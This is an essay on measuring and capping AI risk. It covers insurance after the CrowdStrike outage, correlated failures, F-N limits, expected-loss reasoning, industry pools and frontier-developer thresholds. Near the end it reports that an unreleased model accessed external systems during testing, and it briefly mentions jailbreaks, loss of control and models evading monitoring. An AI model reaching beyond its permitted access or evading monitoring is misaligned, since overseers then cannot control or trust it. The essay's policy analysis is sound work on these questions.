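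Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates the outage's direct losses for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. The outage affected 125 of them, and losses varied widely by industry. Six airlines lost about $860 million in total, while the whole manufacturing sector lost $36 million. Parametrix, which sells insurance against such outages, expected cyber policies to cover 10 to 20 percent of the $5.4 billion.

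The reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter put insured losses at $300 million to $1 billion in *A Closer Look* (2024), and Fortune (2024) reported an estimate of $400 million to $1.5 billion from the analytics firm CyberCube. All three estimates date from the two weeks after the outage and come from models rather than paid claims. In all three, insurers bear a small part of the loss. Guy Carpenter's range is 2 to 6 percent of the $15.8 billion that cyber insurers collected in premiums. A year later, industry sources told Insurance Insider US that the financial effects had been negligible, though they also described a "close call" (*The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on*).

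Insurers avoided large losses partly because fewer than 1 percent of companies with cyber insurance were affected. Policies also usually pay for business interruption only after a waiting period of four to 12 hours, and many companies had high deductibles and low limits. These terms left companies with at least 80 percent of the loss, by Parametrix's figures, and kept the insurers' share within what they could tolerate. CrowdStrike offered customers about $60 million in credits, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. That is about 1 percent of the Fortune 500's losses.

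A faulty AI model could be harder to contain than a computer crash. A crash is obvious, but a model that recommends slightly wrong doses may keep doing so for weeks before anyone notices. A waiting period would not protect an insurer from the resulting lawsuits, because it applies to claims for business interruption, not injury.

### Capping exposure and imagining the worst

An insurer can limit its total exposure without knowing how likely a fault is. If it can afford to lose $100 million, it could sell no more than 100 policies of $1 million each to users of any one model. It could instead sell 1,000 of these policies and pay at most $100 million for losses from a single cause, but if every customer lost $1 million, each would recover only $100,000. Either way, the insurer has to know which model each customer uses, including models built into other companies' software. Trout and colleagues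 say nobody systematically tracks this.

AI insurers currently rely on low coverage limits and on exclusions for large failures at model suppliers. None of the products that Leung and colleagues examined covered the combined losses from a shared model's failure. Leung and colleagues also consider whether investors could take on this risk through catastrophe bonds, which pay out when a measurable event occurs, such as a hurricane of a certain strength. AI has no accepted trigger of this kind, since the length of an outage may be a poor measure of customers' losses.

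Insurers use stress scenarios to measure their exposure, describing one damaging event in detail and calculating what it would cost them. For example, 600 of an insurer's 1,000 customers might use the same model, and a faulty update might go unnoticed for three days and cost 40 percent of them $1 million each. The insurer would owe $240 million (600 × 0.4 × $1 million). If it has only $100 million to pay claims, it has sold too many policies, however unlikely the event is.

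The Lloyd's Market Association (2026), which represents insurers in the Lloyd's market, has listed possible AI losses for each kind of insurance, including contamination from an AI-controlled drinking water system. Trout and colleagues want scenarios to also include the largest probable loss, how it would spread and how much capital it would use up.

Scenarios cover only events that somebody has imagined. After the CrowdStrike outage, Guy Carpenter found that cyber models had no specific scenario for a widespread outage caused by a software update, so it had to adapt similar ones. Losses are also uncertain, even after the event. Actuarial Review reports that CyberCube estimated insured losses from an Amazon cloud outage in October 2025 at between $38 million and $581 million.

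### More suppliers and slower releases

Spreading customers across several models reduces the largest loss. The table assumes that each model has a 1 percent yearly chance of a fault that costs all of its users $1 million, and that the faults are independent.

| Number of models | Policies on each | Yearly chance of at least one fault | Losses in a 1-in-200 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1% | 1,000 |
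| 2 | 500 | 2% | 500 |
| 10 | 100 | 9.6% | 100 |

The expected number of losses is ten in every row. With ten models, the insurer pays smaller claims more often and needs a tenth as much money. But if there is also a 1 percent chance of a jailbreak that works on all ten models and costs every customer $1 million, there are again 1,000 losses in the 1-in-200 year.

Buyers can look for models that behave differently instead of just counting suppliers. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how differently 38 models write answers to ordinary prompts and used this to choose groups of five. Answering by majority vote, these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups chosen at random. This gain is useful but far smaller than the tenfold improvement in the table.

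Staged release limits how many people a new fault can reach. A developer gives an update to a small share of users and watches for problems before extending it to more. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 percent of the computers that crashed and stopped there, it would have disabled about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million. However, Guy Carpenter warns that delaying security updates leaves customers open to new attacks, and the same would be true of delaying an update that closes a jailbreak. Staged release works best for faults that show up quickly, and does little against a weakness that goes unnoticed until an attacker finds it after everyone has the model.

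### A separate limit for societal risk

Alongside an individual risk limit for the dosing system, a regulator could set a societal one: "The chance that one fault kills 50 or more patients, across all hospitals, must stay below 1 in 5,000 per year." If 400 hospitals used the system, the faulty update would kill an average of five patients in each, and no single hospital would record a disaster on that scale. The limit therefore has to count deaths across all hospitals and apply to the developer, or to a regulator who can see the total.

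A limit set at a single number of deaths can be misleading about the benefit of using diverse models. Suppose hospitals divide the 2 million patients among ten models, each with its own 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of the same kind of fault. One fault would then kill 200 people instead of 2,000, but the yearly chance of at least one fault would rise to about 1 in 100. Under a limit that counts only how often events kill 50 or more people, ten models look ten times worse than one. A full F-N line can reflect the benefit of smaller events. With the slope of −1.5 from Lewis's example, it allows events with 200 deaths about 32 times as often as events with 2,000, so replacing the larger events with smaller ones that are ten times as frequent counts as an improvement.

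The developer would also struggle to prove that a fault has less than a 1 in 5,000 chance per year, because rare harms are hard to estimate. The developer has more control over how many patients a fault could kill. If the worst plausible fault kills one patient in 1,000 before anyone notices, limiting a new version to fewer than 50,000 patients keeps the expected deaths from that fault below 50, however likely the fault is. This still depends on estimating how deadly a fault could be. Serving all 2 million patients would also take more than 40 separate versions, so a regulator would probably have to let the number of patients grow as evidence about each version accumulated.

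## Catastrophic harms and the limits of expected loss

Limiting how many patients use a model that sets drug doses also limits how many could die from its errors. This doesn't work for harms like an engineered pandemic, which would spread to people who had never used the model. For harms on that scale, analysts usually begin with the expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by its severity. A one in a million yearly chance of killing all 8 billion people equals 8,000 expected deaths a year.

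Unrelated accidents that killed 8,000 people every year would have the same expected loss. But people can learn from ordinary accidents and compensate the victims' families. Nobody could do either after human extinction, and no later generations would be born. If an analyst counted 100 future lives for each present one, the expected loss would be about 800,000 lives a year, but there is no way to determine from the calculation whether those future lives should count.

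The result also depends on a probability that nobody can measure, as in the ALARP calculation for a frontier developer. If the estimate of that probability is off by a factor of ten, the 8,000 expected deaths could be 80,000 or 800.

Expected loss is still useful for exposing risks that only sound negligible. Physicists once calculated the chance that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, would create a hypothetical particle that would destroy the Earth. One group put the chance below 2 in 100 million. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out that this bound allowed for 120 expected deaths, and that another group's most cautious bound allowed for 60,000. Few people would approve an experiment that they expected to kill 120 others, though the actual risk may have been far below either bound.

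### Extending the British limit

On an F-N graph, HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 per year for accidents with 50 or more deaths is a single point. A regulator could draw a line from that point to 8 billion deaths:

*yearly limit for N or more deaths = (1 ÷ 5,000) × (50 ÷ N)^a*

Here *a* is the steepness of the line. With a slope of −1 (*a* = 1), an event ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare, and the limit for 8 billion deaths is about 1.25 in a trillion per year. With a slope of −2, an event ten times as deadly must be 100 times as rare, and the limit is about 8 in 10²¹. Lewis's slope of −1.5 gives a limit of about 1 in 10¹⁶.

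HSE assumed a slope of −1 in its withdrawn guidance on chemical hazards. It preferred to judge sites by expected deaths, because research had questioned giving large accidents extra weight. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter, attributes a slope of −2 to the public's aversion to accidents with many deaths. *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability* (Spouge and Skjong, 2015), a report for the European Maritime Safety Agency, lists a slope of −2 for industrial sites in the Netherlands and −1 in Hong Kong.

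Spouge and Skjong also cite surveys that undermine the usual argument for −2. Once researchers removed other factors, such as blame and lack of control, people did not want to give more weight to rare accidents with many deaths. However, these surveys concern ordinary disasters, and someone could reject extra weight for a train crash but still want it for extinction, from which nobody could recover.

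Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that all such lines are inconsistent, and would minimize average harm instead. Spouge and Skjong warn, for example, that if every passenger ship has to meet the same FN-line, operators may replace one large ship with several small ones and increase total deaths.

Neither figure for 8 billion deaths is well supported, because the calculation extends HSE's criterion to events 160 million times as deadly. Hong Kong's line stops at 1,000 deaths. No one could verify that a developer had met either limit, so the developer would have to rely entirely on a theoretical argument. A chance of 1.25 in a trillion per year means an average of one event every 800 billion years, nearly 60 times the age of the universe.

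### When the analysis may be wrong

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the chance only if the report's argument is sound. The full probability has two parts:

*P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)*

In their example, the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The chance of both is one in a million, so the total probability of catastrophe is about 1,000 times the report's figure. More precise calculations in the report would hardly change the total, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

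A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Studies suggest that even in hospitals, where a mistake can kill a patient, about 1 to 2 percent of drug administrations involve a dosing error.

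Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in an argument's theory, its model and its calculations. An AI developer might wrongly assume that tests reveal everything its system can do, overlook a way for criminals to use it, or mistype a probability. If the theory and the calculations each have a 99.9 percent chance of being right, and the model has a 99 percent chance, there is a 1.2 percent chance that at least one is wrong.

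Suppose a developer's analysis puts the yearly chance of extinction at exactly 1.25 in a trillion, the limit for a slope of −1. If the analysis has the error rates from the one-in-a-billion example, the chance is about one in a million, or 800,000 times the limit. A second, independent argument of the same quality would lower the chance to about one in a billion, because both arguments would be flawed only one time in a million. That is still 800 times the limit. Independent arguments are also hard to find for AI, since most arguments rely on tests of the same model.

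One objection is that a flaw could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than the report estimated. Ord and colleagues reply that almost any other value is higher than an estimate close to zero. Their argument therefore applies only to very low estimates. If an analyst puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent, correcting a mistake could move the figure in either direction.

The formula also can't reliably replace the original estimate, because it depends on a guess about how likely catastrophe is if the argument is flawed. It mainly gives readers a reason to distrust extremely small numbers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which considers how courts should treat such numbers, mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰, but no human argument is reliable enough to support that figure.

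### Heavy-tailed losses

An average is most informative when no single case dominates it. The tallest of 1,000 people adds little to their combined height, but the richest may own more than all the others together. Losses are heavy-tailed when they are distributed like wealth, with a few enormous events accounting for much of the total.

Suppose accidents of a certain kind kill N or more people once every N years on average, for every N up to 8 billion. Accidents that kill at least 10 people then happen once every 10 years, and those that kill at least 1,000 happen once every 1,000 years. Each tenfold range of sizes, such as 10 to 100 deaths or 100 to 1,000, adds about 2.3 expected deaths a year. Accidents with fewer than 1,000 deaths account for about 7 expected deaths a year, and larger ones for about 16.

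An organization with 50 years of records would have a 95 percent chance of never having recorded one of the larger accidents. Its records would then leave out about 70 percent of the expected deaths. If accidents instead became 100 times as rare with each tenfold increase in size, the largest would add almost nothing to the expected deaths, and the same records would give a good estimate of the total.

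Nobody has enough data to know which pattern AI harms follow. Trout and colleagues see signs that the tail is getting heavier, because the worst incidents went from a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. This evidence is weak because many more people were using AI by 2025, and the worst of many incidents will usually be worse than the worst of a few, even if the underlying risk has not changed.

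### A fixed ceiling

Some researchers want a numerical limit on the chance of an AI catastrophe. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose that regulators set it through a democratic process, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. Until then, they want developers to publish their own limits and justify any that are much looser than those of other industries.

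Advocates have mostly argued for having a ceiling without saying what it should be. Campos and colleagues give a limit of "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure, but only as an example. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues for such limits without proposing a number, and Raman and colleagues say they do not explicitly draw red lines for intolerable outcomes.

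These writers borrow their figures mainly from aviation and nuclear power. Under the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year could have one such failure every 20 years. The British nuclear limits that Ziosi and colleagues cite match HSE's bands for the public. The table applies these limits, and those from the F-N line, to an event that would kill everyone.

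| Borrowed limit | Yearly chance it would allow | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| British nuclear, unacceptable above | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| Aviation, for one system running all year | 1 in 114,000 | 70,000 |
| British nuclear, broadly acceptable below | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| British 50-death criterion, slope −1 | 1.25 in a trillion | 0.01 |
| Kent, from radiation safety policy | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.000008 |
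| British 50-death criterion, slope −2 | 8 in 10²¹ | practically none |

The strictest limit is more than 10¹⁶ times as strict as the loosest. The nuclear and aviation figures allow so many expected deaths because they were meant for one exposed person or one aircraft. The aviation figure is also a rate per hour of operation, so the total risk it allows grows with use. If a million copies of an AI agent ran all year and each had a one in a billion chance per hour of causing a catastrophe, they would cause about nine catastrophes a year on average.

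Spouge and Skjong argue against applying any industry's limits on societal risk to another industry, because the benefits differ. When Dutch authorities applied their limits for industrial sites to Schiphol airport, the airport greatly exceeded them. Spouge and Skjong concluded that the limits did not suit airports, not that the airport was unacceptable. An AI developer that exceeded a limit borrowed from another industry could likewise argue that the limit does not suit AI.

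But even a crude ceiling could reveal, without precise measurement, a disagreement that vague language hides. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. Even spread over a century, 10 percent is about 1 in 1,000 per year. Anyone who believes that estimate must either reject a ceiling of one in a million or accept that the industry as a whole is far above it.

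### A ban on certain capabilities

Governments could instead forbid developers from building systems with certain abilities. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for all the relevant companies and governments to coordinate to halt the race towards AI that far surpasses humans. It cites the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who in 2023 put the probability that AI "turns out catastrophic" at 20 percent. In a survey the same year, 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 percent or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

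Supporters of a ban do not need these estimates to be precise. If the chance of extinction is near 10 percent, it exceeds every limit in the table, and the decision would be the same even if the estimate were off by a factor of ten. But the estimates are opinions, and surveying experts can't show whether they are right.

Opponents can make a stronger argument about enforcement, because if only careful developers obeyed a ban, the least careful ones would end up ahead. This is mainly an objection to a partial ban, which is why supporters want a worldwide one. Enforcing a worldwide ban would still require detecting secret projects and defining the forbidden abilities precisely enough for inspectors to agree on them. Companies have not defined their own capability thresholds that precisely.

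### Precaution until safety is shown

Under a precautionary rule, a developer may not proceed until it has shown that its system is safe. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it needs to be before decision-makers take it seriously. It cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warning, but managers still had to decide whether to launch. Raman and colleagues similarly favor "affirmative safety", which puts the burden of proof on the developer.

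Critics call one problem with this reasoning "Pascal's mugging", after an imaginary unarmed robber who threatens a harm so vast that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing over the money. If tiny probabilities count, anyone could block any project by describing a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true of many published estimates, but *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) associates the AI researcher Yann LeCun with a figure below 0.01 percent.

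A harder problem is deciding what would count as proof of safety. Feakins and colleagues do not think clean test results are enough. If Ord and colleagues are right about flawed arguments, no developer could show that the chance of extinction is below one in a trillion. Without a standard of proof, precaution could become a permanent ban. If a regulator sets a standard, it must again choose a ceiling on risk, although precaution would still determine who loses when the evidence is unclear.

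### Counting the benefits and the cost of delay

Economists object that all three approaches can ignore what society gives up. *The Economics of p(doom)* examines how high a probability of catastrophe a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. It reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5 percent on average, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points.

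The same approach applies to delaying advanced AI. Suppose the technology would save a million lives a year through better medicine. A one-year delay then saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000 (1 million ÷ 8 billion). If safety research during that year would cut the chance from 3 percent to 2.9 percent, the delay would avert 8 million expected deaths, but a cut from 0.01 percent to 0.009 percent would avert only 80,000.

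With this calculation, advocates of delay have to count the patients who would die waiting. But the method can settle little when people disagree about its inputs. Someone who counts 100 future lives for each present one would multiply the 80,000 by about 100 and favor the delay after all. Someone who thinks rivals would use the year to catch up might expect no reduction in risk.

### Who would pay

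Private insurers can bear only a small part of a catastrophic loss. Specialist AI policies stop at about $50 million, and Trout doubts that ordinary insurers would go much above $500 million. The damage can also spread far beyond the direct losses. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the attacks of September 11, 2001 cost about $150 billion in today's money, including about $56 billion for lost lives and property. Insurers then excluded terrorism from many policies, which grounded airlines and halted construction projects whose lenders required cover.

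The United States faced a similar shortage of insurance for nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, private insurers now pay roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident, and the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion. Most of the industry's share comes from charges on all operators after an accident, so each has a financial interest in the safety of the others. Trout and colleagues describe the government as covering any damage beyond that, which would be about $86.5 billion for a $100 billion accident.

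In 2026, Trout and colleagues and CSIS both proposed a similar arrangement for AI. Under Trout and colleagues' proposal, a mutual insurer owned by the leading developers would cover losses up to a limit, and a government guarantee would cover losses above it. In return, the government could require better security or charge premiums. It could also share summary results from classified tests of dangerous abilities. Trout and colleagues also consider catastrophe bonds, but these supply only about 0.5 percent of cover in the cyber insurance market. CSIS attributes to Trout and colleagues a first layer of about $500 million and an industry pool in the low tens of billions, although Trout and colleagues call the proportions in their diagram illustrative.

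An AI pool would have far fewer members than an ordinary insurance market. If five developers shared a $13 billion layer equally, each would owe $2.6 billion after a disaster, and the one that caused it might already be bankrupt. Trout and colleagues mention a rule that would make the rest of the industry pay what a bankrupt developer could not. Like a mutual, the rule would encourage developers to police one another, but they might also use safety rules to keep out new competitors.

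CSIS proposes preparing the guarantee now but waiting for better incident data before setting its size. It also wants Congress to define in advance what counts as an AI catastrophe. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought until 2024 over a claim of roughly $1.4 billion, because the insurers argued that an exclusion for acts of war applied.

The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect worries about insuring AI to prove exaggerated, since existing policies already pay some claims. CSIS answers that if Abraham and Sharkey are right, the guarantee will never be used and will cost nothing. That is too optimistic, because a guarantee can encourage risk-taking before anyone claims on it. Trout and colleagues report evidence that the federal terrorism insurance program, which they consider simply a subsidy, has encouraged risk-taking.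 They prefer Price-Anderson because the industry pays first, and they note that it has earned the government a modest profit.

No such scheme could compensate people for the worst disasters. At $10 million per death, an event that killed 10 million people would cost $100 trillion, close to a year's output of the world economy. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed making developers pay after near misses instead. If an AI system caused $10 million of damage but had a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion, a court could add $1 billion in punitive damages for the disaster that did not happen. The developer would then have a reason to prevent catastrophes it could never pay for. But the court would have to estimate the same kind of probability that regulators are unable to estimate.

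## Turning a stated level into rules for training and release

Engineers need more than a limit on the yearly chance of a disaster to decide whether to start a training run or release a finished model. Campos and colleagues describe how to convert such a limit into rules by pairing a threshold for what a model can do with a threshold for how well its safeguards must work. When a model reaches the capability threshold, the developer must meet the safeguard threshold or stop.

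A hypothetical developer will accept a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that its models contribute to an event killing 1,000 or more people. This figure and those that follow from it are made up to illustrate the steps and are not recommendations.

### Dividing the limit among dangers

In Campos and colleagues' approach, a developer can divide its overall limit among different abilities. The hypothetical developer divides its limit equally among weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation, so each gets 1 in 40,000 per year. If every danger stays within its share, the chance of at least one such event in a year cannot exceed 1 in 10,000. This holds even if the dangers are correlated, because the chance of at least one event is never greater than the sum of the separate chances.

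The shares need not be equal. A company that mainly sells coding tools might allow 1 in 20,000 for cyberattacks and 1 in 60,000 for each of the others. Campos and colleagues would let experts guide the division, considering each ability's benefits and the company's strategic priorities. Commercial aims would then influence which dangers the public faces, but the total risk would not grow, because a manager who wanted to allow more cyber risk would have to allow less of another risk.

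Neither division sets aside a share for dangers that nobody has identified. Campos and colleagues want testers to search for these without a fixed list. For example, a model that learned nothing dangerous in training may still help with a biological weapon if it can read long technical papers that a user supplies. The developer could reserve a fifth share for unidentified dangers, which would reduce each share to 1 in 50,000.

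### Finding the capability threshold

The developer next writes scenarios for each danger and estimates the probability of each step. For weapons, it might estimate a 10 percent chance each year that a capable group attempts an attack, a 10 percent chance that an unprotected model gives the group the help it needs, and a 10 percent chance that the attack kills 1,000 or more people. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, which is 40 times the share.

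The middle step depends on the model's ability, so the developer asks experts how the risk would change with the model's score on a test. Campos and colleagues suggest choosing the test's tasks for this purpose. For example, they would ask security specialists which task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. The table gives invented answers for a test of weapons-related laboratory work.

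| Test score | Yearly risk without safeguards | Reduction needed to meet the share | Reduction needed with a tenfold margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 400,000 | none | none |
| 40% | 1 in 40,000 | none | 10-fold (90%) |
| 60% | 1 in 8,000 | 5-fold (80%) | 50-fold (98%) |
| 80% | 1 in 1,000 | 40-fold (97.5%) | 400-fold (99.75%) |

Without a margin, the capability threshold is a score of 40 percent, because above that score the risk exceeds the share unless the developer adds safeguards.

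*Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* argues that a company picks a risk tolerance whenever it sets a capability threshold, even if it doesn't realize this. It describes a typical argument about whether a company's safeguards are strong enough. One person fears an attack that kills more than a million people, and the other estimates the chance of this at about 5 percent. They then have to discuss whether 5 percent is acceptable, which no test of the model can settle. A table like the one above at least separates disagreement about the limit from disagreement about the estimates, so a critic can accept one and reject the other.

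Campos and colleagues concede that figures like those in the second column are hard to estimate with current methods. Their own example, which pairs a 60 percent score on a cybersecurity benchmark with a certain level of security, is fictional.

### How strong the safeguards must be

A model that scores 80 percent needs safeguards that prevent 97.5 percent of the attacks it would otherwise make possible, a 40-fold cut in risk. Campos and colleagues want developers to set targets for protection against theft and for safeguards on models in use, such as filters and refusals. For the most capable models, they also want positive evidence that the model will not cause harm. They wrote in 2025 that nobody could yet provide this with high confidence.

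The 97.5 percent covers every route to an attack. If the group has a 5 percent chance of obtaining a stolen copy of the model without filters, then however good the filters are, theft alone creates a risk of 1 in 20,000, which is twice the share.

The percentage also refers to attacks, not single requests. Attackers can keep trying, so if each group makes 100 independent attempts, a filter would have to block about 99.975 percent of requests to stop 97.5 percent of the groups.

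A margin allows for errors in these estimates. With a tenfold margin, the developer aims for 1 in 400,000 instead of 1 in 40,000, so the safeguards must cut the risk 400-fold, which means preventing 99.75 percent of attacks. The capability threshold also drops from a score of 40 percent to 20 percent. By the 3/n rule, the developer would need 1,200 independent simulated attacks with no successes to support the 99.75 percent figure, compared with 120 for the 97.5 percent required without the margin.

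To make the test score cautious as well, Campos and colleagues want evaluators to estimate the most a model could do and to put in at least as much effort as a real attacker would.

### When to hold a training run

If its best safeguards cut the risk 100-fold, the developer can release a model that scores 60 percent, which needs a 50-fold reduction, but not one that scores 80 percent. Campos and colleagues point out that any two of the tolerance, the capability threshold and the safeguard threshold determine the third. Because few safeguards exist for the worst risks, developers can mostly vary only how capable their models are. If the safeguards fall short, Campos and colleagues would pause development until the safeguards improve.

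Most of this work can happen before the final training run. Scaling laws predict a model's performance from the computing power and data used to train it, so developers can use them to see which thresholds the model will probably cross. Early planning matters because strong protection against theft takes a long time to build. The invented developer would therefore not start training a model it expected to score 80 percent until it had a credible plan for 400-fold safeguards.

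Forecasts can be wrong, so the developer also has to test the model during training and after release. Campos and colleagues would schedule tests by the amount of computing power used and also by the calendar, because new tools and prompting methods can make a model more capable after training ends. Loss of control could also happen before release, so a training run can use up part of its share of the acceptable risk even if the developer never releases the model.

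### Ten developers with the same limit

If ten developers each adopt the yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 and take on that much risk, the public faces a yearly risk of about 1 in 1,000, even though every developer has met its limit.

Keeping the public's total risk at 1 in 10,000 would limit each of the ten developers to 1 in 100,000, and each danger from a developer to 1 in 400,000. With the tenfold margin, safeguards for the model that scores 80 percent would have to cut the risk 4,000-fold, preventing 99.975 percent of attacks. If an eleventh developer joined, the others' shares would have to shrink or the total would exceed the limit.

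A developer can't make this division alone because it doesn't control how many rivals it has or how much risk they accept. It can still state how many developers it assumed and publish what the total risk would be if each accepted the same level of risk.

The same arithmetic applies within a company. Campos and colleagues suggest a register that records, for each danger, the risk from the developer's riskiest model. If the share allotted to an attack is 1 in 40,000 and the developer runs three models that each create a separate risk of that size, the register would show a risk within the share, even though the total was about three times too high.

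### Who signs and what reopens the decision

Campos and colleagues want a named senior manager to be responsible for each danger and to follow written rules when deciding whether to proceed. A separate chief risk officer would challenge those decisions without making them, the board would oversee both, and auditors would check whether the process worked. In the example, the manager responsible for the weapons share would sign a statement that the remaining risk was below 1 in 400,000. That manager could not pass the decision to a committee.

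People who challenge a decision have little power if they can only advise. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, the company's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and only a committee of the board oversees leadership's decisions.

A signed decision also needs conditions that reopen it, such as a test score above the forecast, a new jailbreak or a theft. Campos and colleagues would add changes outside the company, like more criminals using language models. Anthropic has committed to publishing an analysis within 30 days if it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has publicly analyzed.

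Developers also revisit decisions after incidents, though later than they would like. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal testing. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, rewards a model for outputs that score well.

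### Perplexity as a yardstick

The procedure depends on a measurement that stands in for danger, and a test of laboratory work covers only one danger. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a general measure called perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. If p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, then:

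*loss = −(average of ln p), and perplexity = e^loss*

A model that gives every correct next piece of text a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely continuations. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. OpenAI measures this loss on internal code that it keeps out of training.

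Pachocki suggests that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone. On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the measure and proposed that developers show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

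One advantage of perplexity is that a developer can predict it before a run. It also captures improvements in training methods that a limit on computing power would miss, and for that reason a METR commenter quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* considered it much better than computing power.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on December 4. He called loss an excellent research tool but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit. It misses the gains from reinforcement learning, and a limit on it would push developers towards more of that training, which may be more dangerous. It is also easy to game. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a developer can change the number through the way it sets up training or formats the evaluation. The same page lists losses for four OpenAI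 models beside their scores on Anthropic's internal index of capability:

| Model | Loss (approximate) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule forbidding any loss below 0.89 would have allowed o3, the most capable of the four models by this index, and blocked GPT-4.5, which scored 12 points lower. The index is Anthropic's own, but the gap is too large to dismiss as a quirk of scoring.

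Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Among reasoning models with public weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as capability at the frontier of those models, with a 95 percent range of 35 to 75 percent. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Companies might also put more effort into methods the cap didn't restrict.

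Losses from different companies are not comparable either, because each company measures on its own code and divides text into pieces of different sizes. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,170. If one company divides the passage into 1,300 pieces, its loss per piece is 0.90. If the other divides it into 1,800, its loss per piece is 0.65, and its model looks far more advanced. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit for this reason. Developers could fix this by measuring loss per character on the same hidden text, but someone independent would have to keep that text out of everyone's training data.

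The invented developer would also need to know which loss corresponds to a risk of 1 in 40,000. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but says he does not know what they will be. Nobody can write a scenario for an unknown ability, so loss is better suited to deciding when to run more tests than whether a model is safe enough. Kaplan also prefers to combine measures, including a model's ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

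### Acting on a forecast

A threshold that depends only on observed ability can take effect too late. Suppose the invented developer's models gain 10 points on the laboratory test every three months, and the safeguards required at 80 percent take a year to build. The developer has to start building them when its models score 40 percent. If it waits until a model reaches 80 percent, it must either halt for a year or operate without adequate safeguards.

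Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can take effect early in this way, because an expected doubling in the pace of progress counts as well as an observed one. The doubling is relative to the fastest pace the company has sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, it relied partly on such expectations rather than on what it had observed in current models.

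Under Anthropic's policy, a model that crosses this threshold counts as "highly capable", and any risk report that covers it must undergo full external review if the public version leaves out important information.

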